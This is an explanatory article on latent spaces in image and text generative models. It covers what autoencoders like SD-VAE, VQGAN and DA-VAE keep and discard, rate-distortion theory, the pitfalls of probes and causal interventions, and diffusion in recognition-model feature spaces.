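# Latent-space compression in generative image and text models: what it captures and what it does not

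## Latent spaces, compression and the ways researchers read them

A generative model is a program that produces new images, text or sound resembling the examples in its training data. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, and producing them all directly takes a great deal of computation. Researchers therefore train a network to convert pictures into a shorter numerical code, and most image generators work on that code instead of on pixels. The space of all possible codes is called a latent space, and the numbers that encode a particular picture are its latents.

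Language models also compute on internal numbers, and people call these a latent space too, although the models aren't trained to make them a shorter version of the text. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Latent Space?* defines the term as a compressed representation in which similar items lie close together and interpolating between points gives meaningful results. This definition fits only some latent spaces well, so the shared name causes confusion.

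### Codes, weights and activations

Dieleman (2025), in *Generative modelling in latent space*, explains autoencoders using a photograph of a dog in a field, with sky in the upper half and grass in the lower. An encoder turns the picture into latents, and a decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of the picture. Typically, the encoder turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 vectors with eight numbers each, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 8,192, a factor of 24. The grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so the vectors in the top rows describe sky. Dieleman likes to think of such latents as "advanced pixels". When displayed as colours, the latents of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, look like noisy, low-resolution pictures in which animals are still recognisable.

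A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers a layer computes for one input, so images of a dog and a bus produce different activations in the same network. Schaerf (2025) points out in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* that a latent space consists of activations, then asks where in a modern image generator such a space might be.

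Given the sentence "A dog is standing in a field," a language model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each layer then recomputes these vectors, so that the vector at "field" comes to carry information about the dog as well. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a path from words into a continuous space and back. The tokens can be joined to recover the exact sentence, but the exact pixels of the dog photograph can't be recovered from its latents.

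### How the models generate

A diffusion model generates by removing noise. During training, a program blends clean latents with random numbers in varying proportions, and a network called the denoiser learns to recover the clean latents. *LDM-is-AE* (2026) describes a now common form in which a number t sets the blend, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean latents. Other versions train the network to predict the noise instead, which is nearly equivalent. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser's prediction to remove a little of it, and repeats this over many steps. The prompt "a dog in a field" guides every step. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoiser uses at several of its layers.

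An autoregressive model builds its output one element at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. Given "A dog is standing in a", a language model might assign a high probability to "field", a fair one to "yard" and almost none to "therefore". The program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The same procedure can generate images once they are represented as sequences. An image tokeniser replaces each patch of a picture with the number of an entry in a fixed list, the codebook, and a model can continue the resulting sequence of numbers as it would a sentence.

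Researchers usually train both kinds of image generator in two stages. They first train an autoencoder, with several penalties for bad reconstructions, until it reproduces images well. They then freeze its weights, encode the whole training set and train the generator on the latents alone. They don't use the decoder in this second stage, but they need it afterwards to turn generated latents into a picture.

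Rombach and colleagues, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, argued that most bits of a digital image record detail that people cannot perceive, and that a mild compression stage could remove this detail before the expensive training began. In the dog photograph, a viewer would still see a field if one random arrangement of grass blades replaced another, but would immediately notice an error of the same size in the dog's eyes. An autoencoder can therefore record that an area contains grass and use its decoder to fill in the blades.

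Compression limits image quality, because the generator cannot learn fine detail that the autoencoder discards. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives this as one reason for returning to pixels, though it acknowledges that latent diffusion remains the standard approach for large text-to-image systems. Other researchers keep the latents but do not freeze the autoencoder. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) trains the tokeniser and generator together and reaches an FID of 1.48 on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Most research on what image latents contain still concerns frozen autoencoders.

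Language models generally don't use a lossy first stage. Dieleman argues that this is because text contains little that can be discarded. Claude Shannon estimated that English is about half redundant, whereas an image can be compressed by several orders of magnitude and still look acceptable to most viewers.

### Five spaces with one name

At least five different things go by the name "latent space" in this literature.

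| Space | What one point in it is | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The random array from which a diffusion model begins | Mostly the composition of the picture |
| Autoencoder code | A grid of vectors from the encoder, or from the generator | The picture that the decoder paints, patch by patch |
| Denoiser layers | The activations of one layer at one denoising step | Structure, content or surface, depending on the layer |
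| Text-encoder vectors | One vector for each token of the prompt | What the picture should show |
| Language-model activations | One vector for each token at each layer | Which token is likely to come next |

Schaerf tested the spaces inside diffusion models for four properties that people tend to expect of any latent space. A space is dense if every point gives a sensible image, smooth if nearby points give similar images, organised if distance matches perceived similarity, and relevant if moving the point changes the output. The starting noise was dense but only partly smooth, and not organised at all. Text vectors were fairly dense and smooth, but a point midway between the vector for a dog and the vector for an astronomer riding a horse produced the interior of a room.

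Researchers disagree about whether the autoencoder's latent space is smooth. Schaerf finds it neither dense, smooth nor organised, and compares decoding it to unpacking a JPEG file. Yu and colleagues describe the latent space of image generators as relatively smooth, with coherent pictures halfway between any two encoded ones. Schaerf's evidence is thin, a handful of examples with altered latents, but Yu and colleagues offer no test, and their description better suits older variational autoencoders that compressed a whole picture into one vector. Training penalises such a network when its codes depart from a bell curve. Modern image autoencoders keep the penalty but, as Dieleman points out, scale it down by several orders of magnitude, so there is little reason to expect a random point in their latent space to decode into a photograph.

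A finding about one of these spaces is therefore not, by itself, evidence about another. For example, the text encoder may have a direction that separates dogs from cats, but the autoencoder's code need not have one, because the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct its input faithfully, not to tell animals apart. A language model's activations need not behave like either, because the model was trained to predict the next token and its activations have no spatial grid.

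### Rate, distortion and three places to look for compression

The vocabulary for what a code keeps and loses comes from rate-distortion theory. The rate is the number of bits a code uses. The distortion is how far the decoded result departs from the original, by whatever measure one has chosen. For a source X and its reconstruction X̂, the theory asks for the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

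R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here d is the chosen measure of distortion, E is an average, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the reconstruction contains about the original. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) explains that lowering the rate typically raises the distortion.

The choice of distortion measure, d, matters a great deal. If the decoder repaints the grass in a picture, the pixel-by-pixel distortion is large, but a viewer would notice almost none of it. The number of values in a code is also a poor guide to its rate. A real number could in principle hold unlimited information, so 24 times fewer values does not mean 24 times fewer bits. How much information each value carries depends on limited precision, added noise and the tendency of networks to learn simple functions. Discrete codes are easier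 to reason about. For example, a picture encoded as 256 tokens from a codebook of 1,024 entries can carry at most 2,560 bits.

Latents that are useful for generation have to keep some redundancy, so the lowest rate is not the goal. Dieleman also considers modelability, meaning how easily a generator can learn the distribution of the latents. File formats such as PNG finish with a lossless step that gives frequent patterns shorter codes. This step scrambles the structure of the picture, so a small change in the image can alter the file beyond recognition. A generator would struggle to learn from such codes.

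So far, "compression" has referred to the code for a single input, but the word has at least two other meanings in discussions of AI. One is the compression of training data into a model's weights. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the Web, referring to the way training imperfectly summarises a huge collection of text in a fixed set of weights. This kind of loss doesn't determine whether the code for one sentence is lossy. A language model can encode "A dog is standing in a field" without losing a letter and still retain only the gist of most pages in its training set.

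The remaining sense of compression concerns which features a layer keeps as it processes an input. A network that only has to tell dogs from cats can discard all information about the grass, including its texture, because the grass does not help it classify the animal. *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026) places this idea, the information bottleneck, within rate-distortion theory by defining distortion as the loss of information about the task. An image autoencoder has to keep the grass because it must reconstruct the whole image, so evidence that a recognition network has discarded something does not show that an autoencoder has.

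### Probes, interventions and similarities

Reconstruction error measures how much an autoencoder lost, but shows little about what the remaining latent values mean. Researchers most often study that with a linear probe. They collect a network's activations for many inputs with known labels, then train a linear model to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe can distinguish nouns from verbs in sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in some accessible form.

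A probe may also score well because it learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed how easily that happens. Hewitt and Liang probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one.

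A probe that learns random labels almost as well as real ones provides very little evidence about the network underneath. The companion article *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to photography, where nobody claims that a camera has learned to recognise objects because a network can classify its photographs. Even the linear probe memorised a fair amount, and ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave better selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because it made each word's identity harder to read off.

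In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues objected that a lookup table solves the control, which makes it unlike any real language task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, adds that the control suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences. A larger problem, which no control of this kind addresses, is that a network may contain information it never uses.

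Causal interventions test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read from it. In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both activation patching and linear probes on a vision network they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying the activations for one shape's patch from a two-shape picture to the same shape in a one-shape picture changed the answer from one to two. The network is small and the pictures are artificial, so the pattern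 may look different elsewhere, but the result is enough to show that probe accuracy alone doesn't establish whether a network uses the information.

Interventions can mislead as well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common methods push activations outside the range that the network produces on its own. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point on its edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point 1.41r from the centre. Later layers sometimes ignore the difference, but sometimes it activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs never reach, and the network produces the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

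In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often this happens. They gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on all of the test prompts, and ran 1.4 million interventions. When the planted pathways involved unusual activity in single units, a method that searches for the most effective direction to change got 81 to 100% of its successes on a gendered-pronoun task mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such activity. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted search on a grammar task. The concern therefore seems to apply most to computer-optimised interventions, though Liu and Chen's check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its usual range.

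Researchers can also compare whole spaces without interpreting their individual directions. The approach began in cognitive neuroscience as representational similarity analysis, which measures how dissimilar each pair of items is in one system and checks whether the same pairs are dissimilar in another. It doesn't require matching individual neurons, so researchers can compare a brain with a network, or an image model with a text model. A variant called mutual nearest neighbours considers only which items are closest to each other. If a photograph of a dog has ten nearest neighbours in each of two models and six of them are the same, its score is 0.6, and the average over all items is the score for the pair of models. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, stress that items can have the same neighbours in two models even when the distances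 between them differ. They also compare each score with scores from shuffled pairings of the items, because picking the best-matching layers out of many raises the score by chance alone.

Two systems can get a high similarity score because they arrange the same items alike, yet work differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained some digit-recognition networks normally and trained others so that their neurons specialized in individual digits. Standard similarity scores hardly differed between the two groups (0.958 and 0.961 on one measure), but the networks with specialized neurons performed worse on blurred images.

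There are three useful questions to ask about a latent space. The first is what the code keeps and what it loses. For the dog photograph, it might keep the dog's outline and the presence of grass but lose each blade's position. The second is which relations an outsider could recover from the code, such as that the dog is nearer than the trees, or that a dog is more like a wolf than like a bus. The third is whether the model uses any of those relations when it produces its next picture or word.

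## The image autoencoder in Stable Diffusion and its discrete-token counterpart

Much of what researchers know about image latents comes from one network, SD-VAE, the autoencoder released with Stable Diffusion. It is still in use. In *It's Not Too Late to Boost Your Latents*, Petsangourakis, Sfikas and Kakogeorgiou (2026) tested six recent image generators that all produce SD-VAE latents. The encoder turns a 256 by 256 pixel image, with three colour values per pixel, into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors with four numbers each. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096, a factor of 48.

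Each vector covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so four numbers replace 192 colour values. In the photograph of the dog in a field, a patch of clear sky gets as many numbers as a patch containing the dog's eye. If the dog is far away and its face is only 16 pixels across, the whole face gets about 16 numbers. The encoder also uses the pixels around each patch, so neighbouring vectors can hold some of the detail, but small objects still get very few numbers.

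Shrinking each side of the image by a factor of eight was a compromise between training speed and image quality. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach and colleagues trained diffusion models of equal size on image codes with each side shrunk by factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32. Training was slow at factors of 1 and 2, and at 32 quality soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much information. After two million training steps, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the pixel model.

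### What each training loss contributes

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise a weighted sum of four penalties, or losses:

L = L_pixel + λ₁ L_perceptual + λ₂ L_adversarial + λ₃ L_KL

The pixel loss is the average squared or absolute difference between the original and the reconstruction. If it were the only loss, the reconstructions would be blurry. Dieleman explains why in *Generative modelling in latent space*. In natural images, the power of a pattern falls with roughly the square of its frequency, so a pattern that repeats ten times as often has about a hundredth of the power. Fine detail therefore adds little to the pixel error, even though viewners notice when it is missing. A network that cannot store the position of every blade of grass gets its lowest squared error by outputting the average of the possibilities, which is flat green, and the latents would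 then contain no information about texture.

The perceptual loss corrects some of this. A second network, pretrained on images and frozen, processes both the original and the reconstruction, and the loss measures how much its activations differ between the two. Grass and a green smear produce different activations, so the encoder has to record that the area is grassy. Without this loss, the latents would hold less information about which texture belongs where.

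For the adversarial loss, a third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real images from reconstructions, and the autoencoder's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes a reconstruction for a real image. This rewards realistic grass even if every blade is in the wrong place, so the latents can record that grass is present and the decoder can fill in the blades. Without the adversarial loss, the latents would have to encode individual blades, or the grass would look smeared.

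*Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) compares two autoencoders by rFID, which is FID computed on reconstructions. The autoencoder of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, trained without perceptual or adversarial losses, scored 32.01. The paper's own autoencoder, trained with both losses and with a code of exactly the same size, scored 1.49. The two networks differ in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the losses.

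The pixel loss is still necessary. Dieleman points out that the perceptual and adversarial losses are hard to optimise and can lead training to bad solutions, which the pixel loss helps prevent.

The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent value, and training draws a random value from the resulting distribution. The KL penalty grows as this distribution departs from a standard bell curve. At full strength, it would severely limit how much information the latents can hold, so developers scale it down heavily. *DA-VAE* (Cai, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer autoencoder trained with the same losses, giving the pixel and perceptual losses a weight of 1, the adversarial loss 0.1 and the KL penalty one millionth. Dieleman thinks a penalty this weak mainly removes outliers and keeps the latents to a reasonable scale, and that people greatly overstate its effect. Without any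 limit on scale, the latents could grow arbitrarily large, which is awkward for a diffusion model that mixes them with noise of a fixed size.

In *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) trained several autoencoders on ImageNet and then trained a diffusion model on the latents of each. Their SD-VAE follows the later Stable Diffusion 3 recipe, so its scores differ from those of the original release. PSNR measures pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale. Higher is better, and a gain of three points means about half the squared error.

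| Autoencoder | PSNR of reconstructions | rFID | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, pixel loss only | 32.18 | 6.21 | 12.92 |
| Variational, pixel loss and KL penalty | 29.40 | 17.41 | 34.60 |
| SD-VAE recipe | 29.85 | 1.89 | 6.49 |

The plain autoencoder reproduced pixels most accurately, but images generated with it were about twice as far from real ones as those generated with SD-VAE. Lee and colleagues trace this to how the decoders respond to errors. When they added noise to the latents, the plain autoencoder's pictures deteriorated faster than SD-VAE's. A generator's latents are never exactly right, so its decoder has to tolerate small errors. SD-VAE's latent space is smooth in this sense: points very close to an encoded picture decode well. The result doesn't show whether a point halfway between two encoded pictures would also decode well.

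### Texture, structure and two kinds of compression

Dieleman suggests laying the autoencoder's reconstruction of the dog photograph over the original and flipping back and forth between them. The two often look identical side by side, but flipping shows large differences, mostly in the grass. The sky is easy to compress because each pixel resembles its neighbours. The grass is unpredictable from one pixel to the next, so an exact record of it would take a lot of data, and viewers don't need one. Dieleman distinguishes stuff like grass from things like the dog's eyes, whose structure a good code has to preserve.

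An autoencoder trained on pixel error alone loses the texture of grass and leaves a green area. SD-VAE instead abstracts the texture into a short description, from which the decoder can generate grass, though not the same grass as in the original image.

Rombach and colleagues call this perceptual compression. They contrast it with semantic compression, in which a model learns what pictures contain and how their parts fit together, for example that a dog standing in a field has its feet in the grass. A diffusion model trained on pixels has to do both. In their system, the autoencoder does the perceptual part, and the diffusion model does the semantic part on the latents.

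*Generative Latent Video Compression* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes how a diffusion model first produces the structure of a picture, which takes few bits, and then uses many more on realistic detail that barely improves pixel accuracy. An autoencoder can therefore save most of the bits without identifying any objects.

This is why Dieleman calls the latents "advanced pixels". Each vector summarises some local texture but not what the picture is about. He adds that most autoencoders are trained without captions, because captions mainly describe high-level content, which the autoencoder doesn't have to encode. A linear probe on SD-VAE's latents predicts the correct ImageNet category only about 8% of the time, so a generator's denoiser has to learn most of what a dog looks like.

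Lee and colleagues doubt that perceptual detail and meaning separate cleanly. A giraffe's coat could count as texture, as a pattern that identifies the animal, or as both. When they grouped SD-VAE's latent vectors for a giraffe picture by similarity, two groups separated the giraffe from the background, but four groups still didn't bring out the coat's pattern. On labelled pictures of rooms, streets and faces, SD-VAE's vectors varied little within a labelled region but also differed too little between regions. Lee and colleagues conclude that SD-VAE's compression erases meaning along with detail.

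That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Grouping vectors by similarity shows which differences are large, but a decoder can also use small ones. The coat pattern could be a slight variation in the latents that the grouping missed. The test does show that the pattern isn't easy to read from the latents, which matters to anyone who wants to edit the coat without changing the rest of the giraffe.

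### Turning a picture into tokens

A diffusion model can work with continuous numbers. The autoregressive models of the 2010s did much better with choices from a fixed list, and VQ-VAE, an autoencoder from 2017, gave them one. VQ stands for vector quantisation. The encoder produces a grid of vectors as before, but the network then replaces each vector ẑ with the nearest entry in a learned codebook:

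k = the index for which ‖ẑ − z_k‖ is smallest

Only the index k has to be stored. The decoder looks up the corresponding entries and reconstructs the image from them. The choice of nearest entry changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient, which training needs to work out how to adjust the network's weights. The usual solution is to copy the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had not happened. One additional loss moves the codebook entries towards the encoder's vectors, and another moves the vectors towards the entries.

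VQ-VAE reduced each side of the image by a factor of 4. VQGAN, by Esser and colleagues, added the perceptual and adversarial losses and reached a factor of 16 with sharp results. SD-VAE, by Rombach and four co-authors, including the other two VQGAN researchers, kept most of VQGAN's method but made the latents continuous.

With a downsampling factor of 16, a 256 by 256 pixel picture becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens. Each token is one of 16,384 codebook entries and takes 14 bits, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so the whole picture takes at most 256 × 14 = 3,584 bits. The raw pixels take 256 × 256 × 3 × 8 = 1,572,864 bits, about 439 times as many. The information content of the tokens is below 3,584 bits because some entries occur more often than others and neighbouring tokens are related.

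Since the size of a discrete code has a definite limit, VQGAN's reconstruction scores show how quality depends on the number of bits.

| Grid of tokens | Codebook entries | Maximum bits per picture | rFID on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 7.94 |
| 16 × 16 | 16,384 | 3,584 | 4.98 |
| 32 × 32 | 8,192 | 13,312 | 1.49 |
| 64 × 64 and 32 × 32 | 512 | 46,080 | 1.45 |

The first few thousand extra bits improve the score a lot. But going from 13,312 to 46,080 bits hardly changes it, and the generator then has to predict a sequence of 5,120 tokens, which Esser and colleagues call impractical.

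Enlarging the codebook keeps the sequence short, but networks often leave most of a big codebook unused. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000 with a Utilization Rate* (2024) found that two earlier variants of VQGAN reconstructed images best with 16,384 entries. The paper's own method used 99% of 100,000 entries and improved both reconstruction and generation. This codebook is about six times as large but adds only about 2.6 bits to each token, for a maximum of roughly 4,250 bits per picture.

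VQGAN's encoder and decoder both combine information from the whole grid, so what a codebook entry looks like depends on the entries around it, rather than being fixed like a picture tile of fur or sky.

Once a picture is a list of numbers, a language model can process it with almost no changes. Suppose the text vocabulary has 50,000 entries, numbered from 0. The image codes can take the numbers from 50,000 to 66,383. A training example consists of the tokens for "A dog is standing in a field," a marker that an image follows, and 256 image tokens, row by row from top to bottom. The model looks up a learned vector for every token and predicts the next token, as it does with text. To draw a picture, it continues from the marker, and VQGAN's decoder turns the predicted codes into pixels.

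DALL-E modelled text and image tokens as one sequence. The token numbering doesn't connect the word "dog" to any image code, so the model has to learn the connection from captioned pictures. Esser and colleagues used the same approach for other kinds of instruction. In front of the image tokens they put either the number of an object category or a depth map that a second VQGAN had turned into tokens.

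### Why the best compressor is not the best code for a generator

Modelability, the ease with which a generator can learn a code, often conflicts with accurate reconstruction. If a code keeps the exact noise in a photograph, the generator has to learn that noise. Latents that hold no information about the image are easy to model but useless. Even when two codes hold the same information, a linear probe may be enough to extract it from one, while the other may need a large network.

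The area each token covers also affects the quality of generated images. Esser and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to generate faces from VQGAN tokens. It could attend to only 256 tokens at a time. When each token covered a small area, those 256 tokens covered only a small part of the face, and the transformer produced no coherent structure. When they shrank each side of the image by a factor of 8, the overall face was right but sometimes had half a beard. A factor of 16, the heaviest compression they tried, worked best. The faces were consistent because the 256 tokens covered the whole face.

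Rombach and colleagues noticed a smaller effect of the same kind. Their autoencoders with a quantisation step reconstructed images slightly worse than those with a KL penalty, but sometimes led to better generated images.

Cai and colleagues measured the conflict more directly. Their autoencoder, DA-VAE, encodes a 512 by 512 pixel picture as a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, with 128 numbers in each. The first 32 numbers come from an existing autoencoder applied to a half-size copy of the picture. The other 96, the detail channels, describe what the half-size copy lacks. With reconstruction losses alone, the detail channels capture noisy residual detail that a diffusion model struggles to learn. They therefore added an alignment loss, which averages the detail channels in groups of three and pulls the 32 averages towards the 32 original numbers, so that both parts of the code have a similar layout.

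The generator did better with a code that reconstructed the pixels less accurately. Without alignment, PSNR was 29.23 and the FID of generated images was 16.37. At the chosen setting, PSNR fell to 28.53, but FID improved to 9.27. Doubling the alignment from there reduced accuracy further, with almost no gain.

In a separate comparison of four autoencoders, SD-VAE had the best PSNR (29.22) but the worst generated images, with an FID of 58.17 compared with 31.51 for DA-VAE. SD-VAE was at a disadvantage because training was short and Cai and colleagues had to merge blocks of 16 SD-VAE vectors into one to give every generator the same number of tokens. The results therefore show more about learning quickly with few tokens than about the best SD-VAE can do.

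Latents that suit a generator can also be compressed further. Guo and colleagues trained a second network to compress the latents of an existing video autoencoder. In their user study, the result rivalled the latest neural video compressors at nearly half the bits. Some of this saving comes from discarding information, and the rest comes from regularities within and between frames that the autoencoder had left in its latents. These regularities are redundant for storage, but a generator can learn from them.

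Dieleman notes that there is no quick test of modelability. Developers have to train a fairly large generator on each candidate code and look at the results, which takes a lot of compute.

### Faces, small text and fine pattern

The losses that matter most to viewers occur where fine detail carries meaning, as in letters and faces. The encoder gives these areas no more latents per patch than it gives grass. The decoder may alter the letters on a distant sign enough to change the words, and a few shifted pixels can make a small face look like someone else's.

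Cai and colleagues tested how much such detail depends on DA-VAE's extra channels. They encoded pictures from ImageNet's validation set, kept the first 32 channels of each vector, and either set the 96 detail channels to zero or replaced them with random numbers before decoding.

| Detail channels | rFID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.47 | 28.53 |
| Set to zero | 2.93 | 24.71 |
| Random | 8.25 | 23.67 |

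With the channels set to zero, the pictures kept their layout, but edges softened, fine textures disappeared, and faces and text lost their detail. The drop in PSNR corresponds to about 2.4 times the squared error. Random values did more damage because the decoder added detail that didn't belong, which distorted faces and made text unreadable.

The test clearly shows that the decoder relies on these channels for fine detail, but it is a less reliable measure of how much they contain. The decoder was never trained with all the detail channels set to zero, so the unfamiliar input may cause part of the damage, a common problem when researchers alter a network's activations. A decoder trained on the original 32 channels alone might well produce sharper pictures. The frequency analysis by Cai and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves the channels unchanged. They found that the detail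 channels vary much more over short distances than the original 32, as expected if they describe edges and texture.

Some of the loss attributed to latents comes from the decoder. Petsangourakis and colleagues kept SD-VAE's encoder unchanged and trained a new transformer decoder on the same latents, which lowered rFID from 0.73 to 0.41. When they also gave the decoder features of the original picture from DINOv2, a network trained to produce features useful for recognition, rFID fell to 0.34. Those features come from outside the latents, so this further drop isn't evidence of what the latents contain.

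In a further experiment, Petsangourakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the DINOv2 features from the latents alone and passed its predictions to the decoder. For images from the generator SiT, this improved FID from 7.58 to 6.58, while making the decoder more than three times as large improved it only to 7.45. Since the predicted features come from the latents, they cannot add information about the particular picture that the latents lack. The improvement could come from information in the latents that the ordinary decoder failed to use, or from general patterns the extra network learned in training about how such objects look. The experiment doesn't separate the two, and both probably contribute.

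In examples where the generator produced its own recognition features along with the latents, the new decoder gave clearer dimples on golf balls and clearer markings on fish. These generated images have no originals to compare them with. Reconstructions do, but rFID compares the statistics of whole sets of images, so a decoder can score well even if it puts realistic dimples in the wrong places. Rombach and colleagues warned in their original paper that the autoencoder could become a bottleneck for tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. A better decoder makes images look sharper, but it can't restore the letters on a sign if the latents don't contain that information.

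## Image generation in the feature space of a recognition model

With SD-VAE, the generator has to learn by itself what pictures show. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead took a network that other researchers had trained for recognition, froze it, and used it as the encoder. They trained only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels, with the usual pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses. They call this a representation autoencoder (RAE).

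The experiments used three encoders. DINOv2 learned without labels to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image. SigLIP2 learned to match images with captions, and MAE learned to fill in hidden image patches. A linear probe then classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories using each encoder's features.

| Encoder | Linear-probe accuracy | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 8.0% | 0.62 |
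| MAE | 68.0% | 0.16 |
| SigLIP2 | 79.1% | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 0.49 |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so SD-VAE's latents hold some information about categories, but a linear probe can extract far more from the other three.

### A code as large as the picture

For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, DINOv2 produces 256 tokens of 768 numbers each. The total, 196,608, is exactly the number of colour values in the picture, while SD-VAE uses only 4,096 numbers. Compression alone therefore doesn't explain why DINOv2's features separate dogs from buses better than SD-VAE's code does.

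Zheng and colleagues also trained generators on raw pixels. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values, so the pixels form a grid of the same shape as the DINOv2 code. After equal training, a generator reached an FID of 4.28 on the DINOv2 code and 51.09 on the pixels. Since the inputs are the same size, the difference must come from how the numbers are organised.

For *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) mainly collected latents from about 1,700 vision models, but they also trained some small networks themselves. They trained the same encoder design either to classify digits, clothes or small photographs or to reconstruct them, changing only the task. The classifier's codes formed compact clusters by category, and these gathered into larger groups that nobody had labelled, such as animals and vehicles. The autoencoder's codes grouped only modestly for digits and clothes,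 and formed no clear clusters for photographs.

Both encoders shrink the picture through the same layers, so compression alone can't explain the clusters. However, the evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which reduce each code to a single coordinate and can distort the distances between groups. The classifier also received the category labels, so its codes unsurprisingly cluster by category. The unlabelled groups are more interesting, and DINOv2 shows on a much larger scale that a network can learn to separate categories without labels.

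Like SD-VAE, MAE learned by reconstructing pixels, yet the probe scored 68% on it. Filling in a dog's hidden head, as MAE had to do, requires some information about dogs, whereas a network can copy a visible head without recognizing it. MAE and SD-VAE differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But together with the other results, it points to the training task rather than the size of the code as the source of semantic clusters. Training may still produce these clusters partly by discarding what the task doesn't need, which is compression in a different sense.

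### Why the first attempt failed

The standard denoiser, a diffusion transformer (DiT), did badly on the DINOv2 code. The small version, DiT-S, had an FID of 215.76, compared with 51.74 on SD-VAE latents. The much larger DiT-XL had an FID of 23.08, compared with 7.13 on SD-VAE latents.

To find out why, Zheng and colleagues trained a denoiser on a single picture, which it only had to memorise. The quality of the copies depended on the denoiser's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The copies were poor at widths below 768, the size of a DINOv2 token, and almost perfect at 768 and above. Doubling the number of layers at a width of 384 barely helped.

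They proved a theorem that accounts for this. The denoiser learns to predict the velocity, ε − x, which is the random noise minus the clean latents. A denoiser of width d first maps each token's n numbers to d numbers, and at the end maps d numbers back to n. If d is smaller than n, its outputs can vary in only d directions, whatever the layers in between do. The noise varies in all n directions, so the denoiser has to miss some of it:

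loss ≥ λ_(d+1) + λ_(d+2) + … + λ_n

The λs are the variances of ε − x along its principal directions, ordered from largest to smallest. With a single picture, x never changes, so all the variance comes from the noise and every λ is 1. The average loss per number is then at least (n − d)/n. For a width d of 384 and tokens of n = 768 numbers, this bound is 0.5, and the measured loss was 0.52. For a width of 768 and tokens of 1,024 numbers, the bound is 0.25, and the measured loss was 0.27. When width and token size were both 768, the loss fell to 0.024.

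The theorem explains the failure of DiT-S, which has a width of 384. It doesn't explain DiT-XL, which is 1,152 wide and so already met the requirement. The main problem there was the amount of noise in training. A token with 768 related numbers stays recognisable under noise that would hide a smaller one, so much of the training was too easy. Zheng and colleagues therefore shifted the blend towards noise. If s was the original share of noise, the new share is

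s′ = αs / (1 + (α − 1)s), with α = √(196,608 / 4,096) ≈ 6.9

A blend that was half noise becomes about 87% noise. This change alone improved DiT-XL's FID from 23.08 to 4.81.

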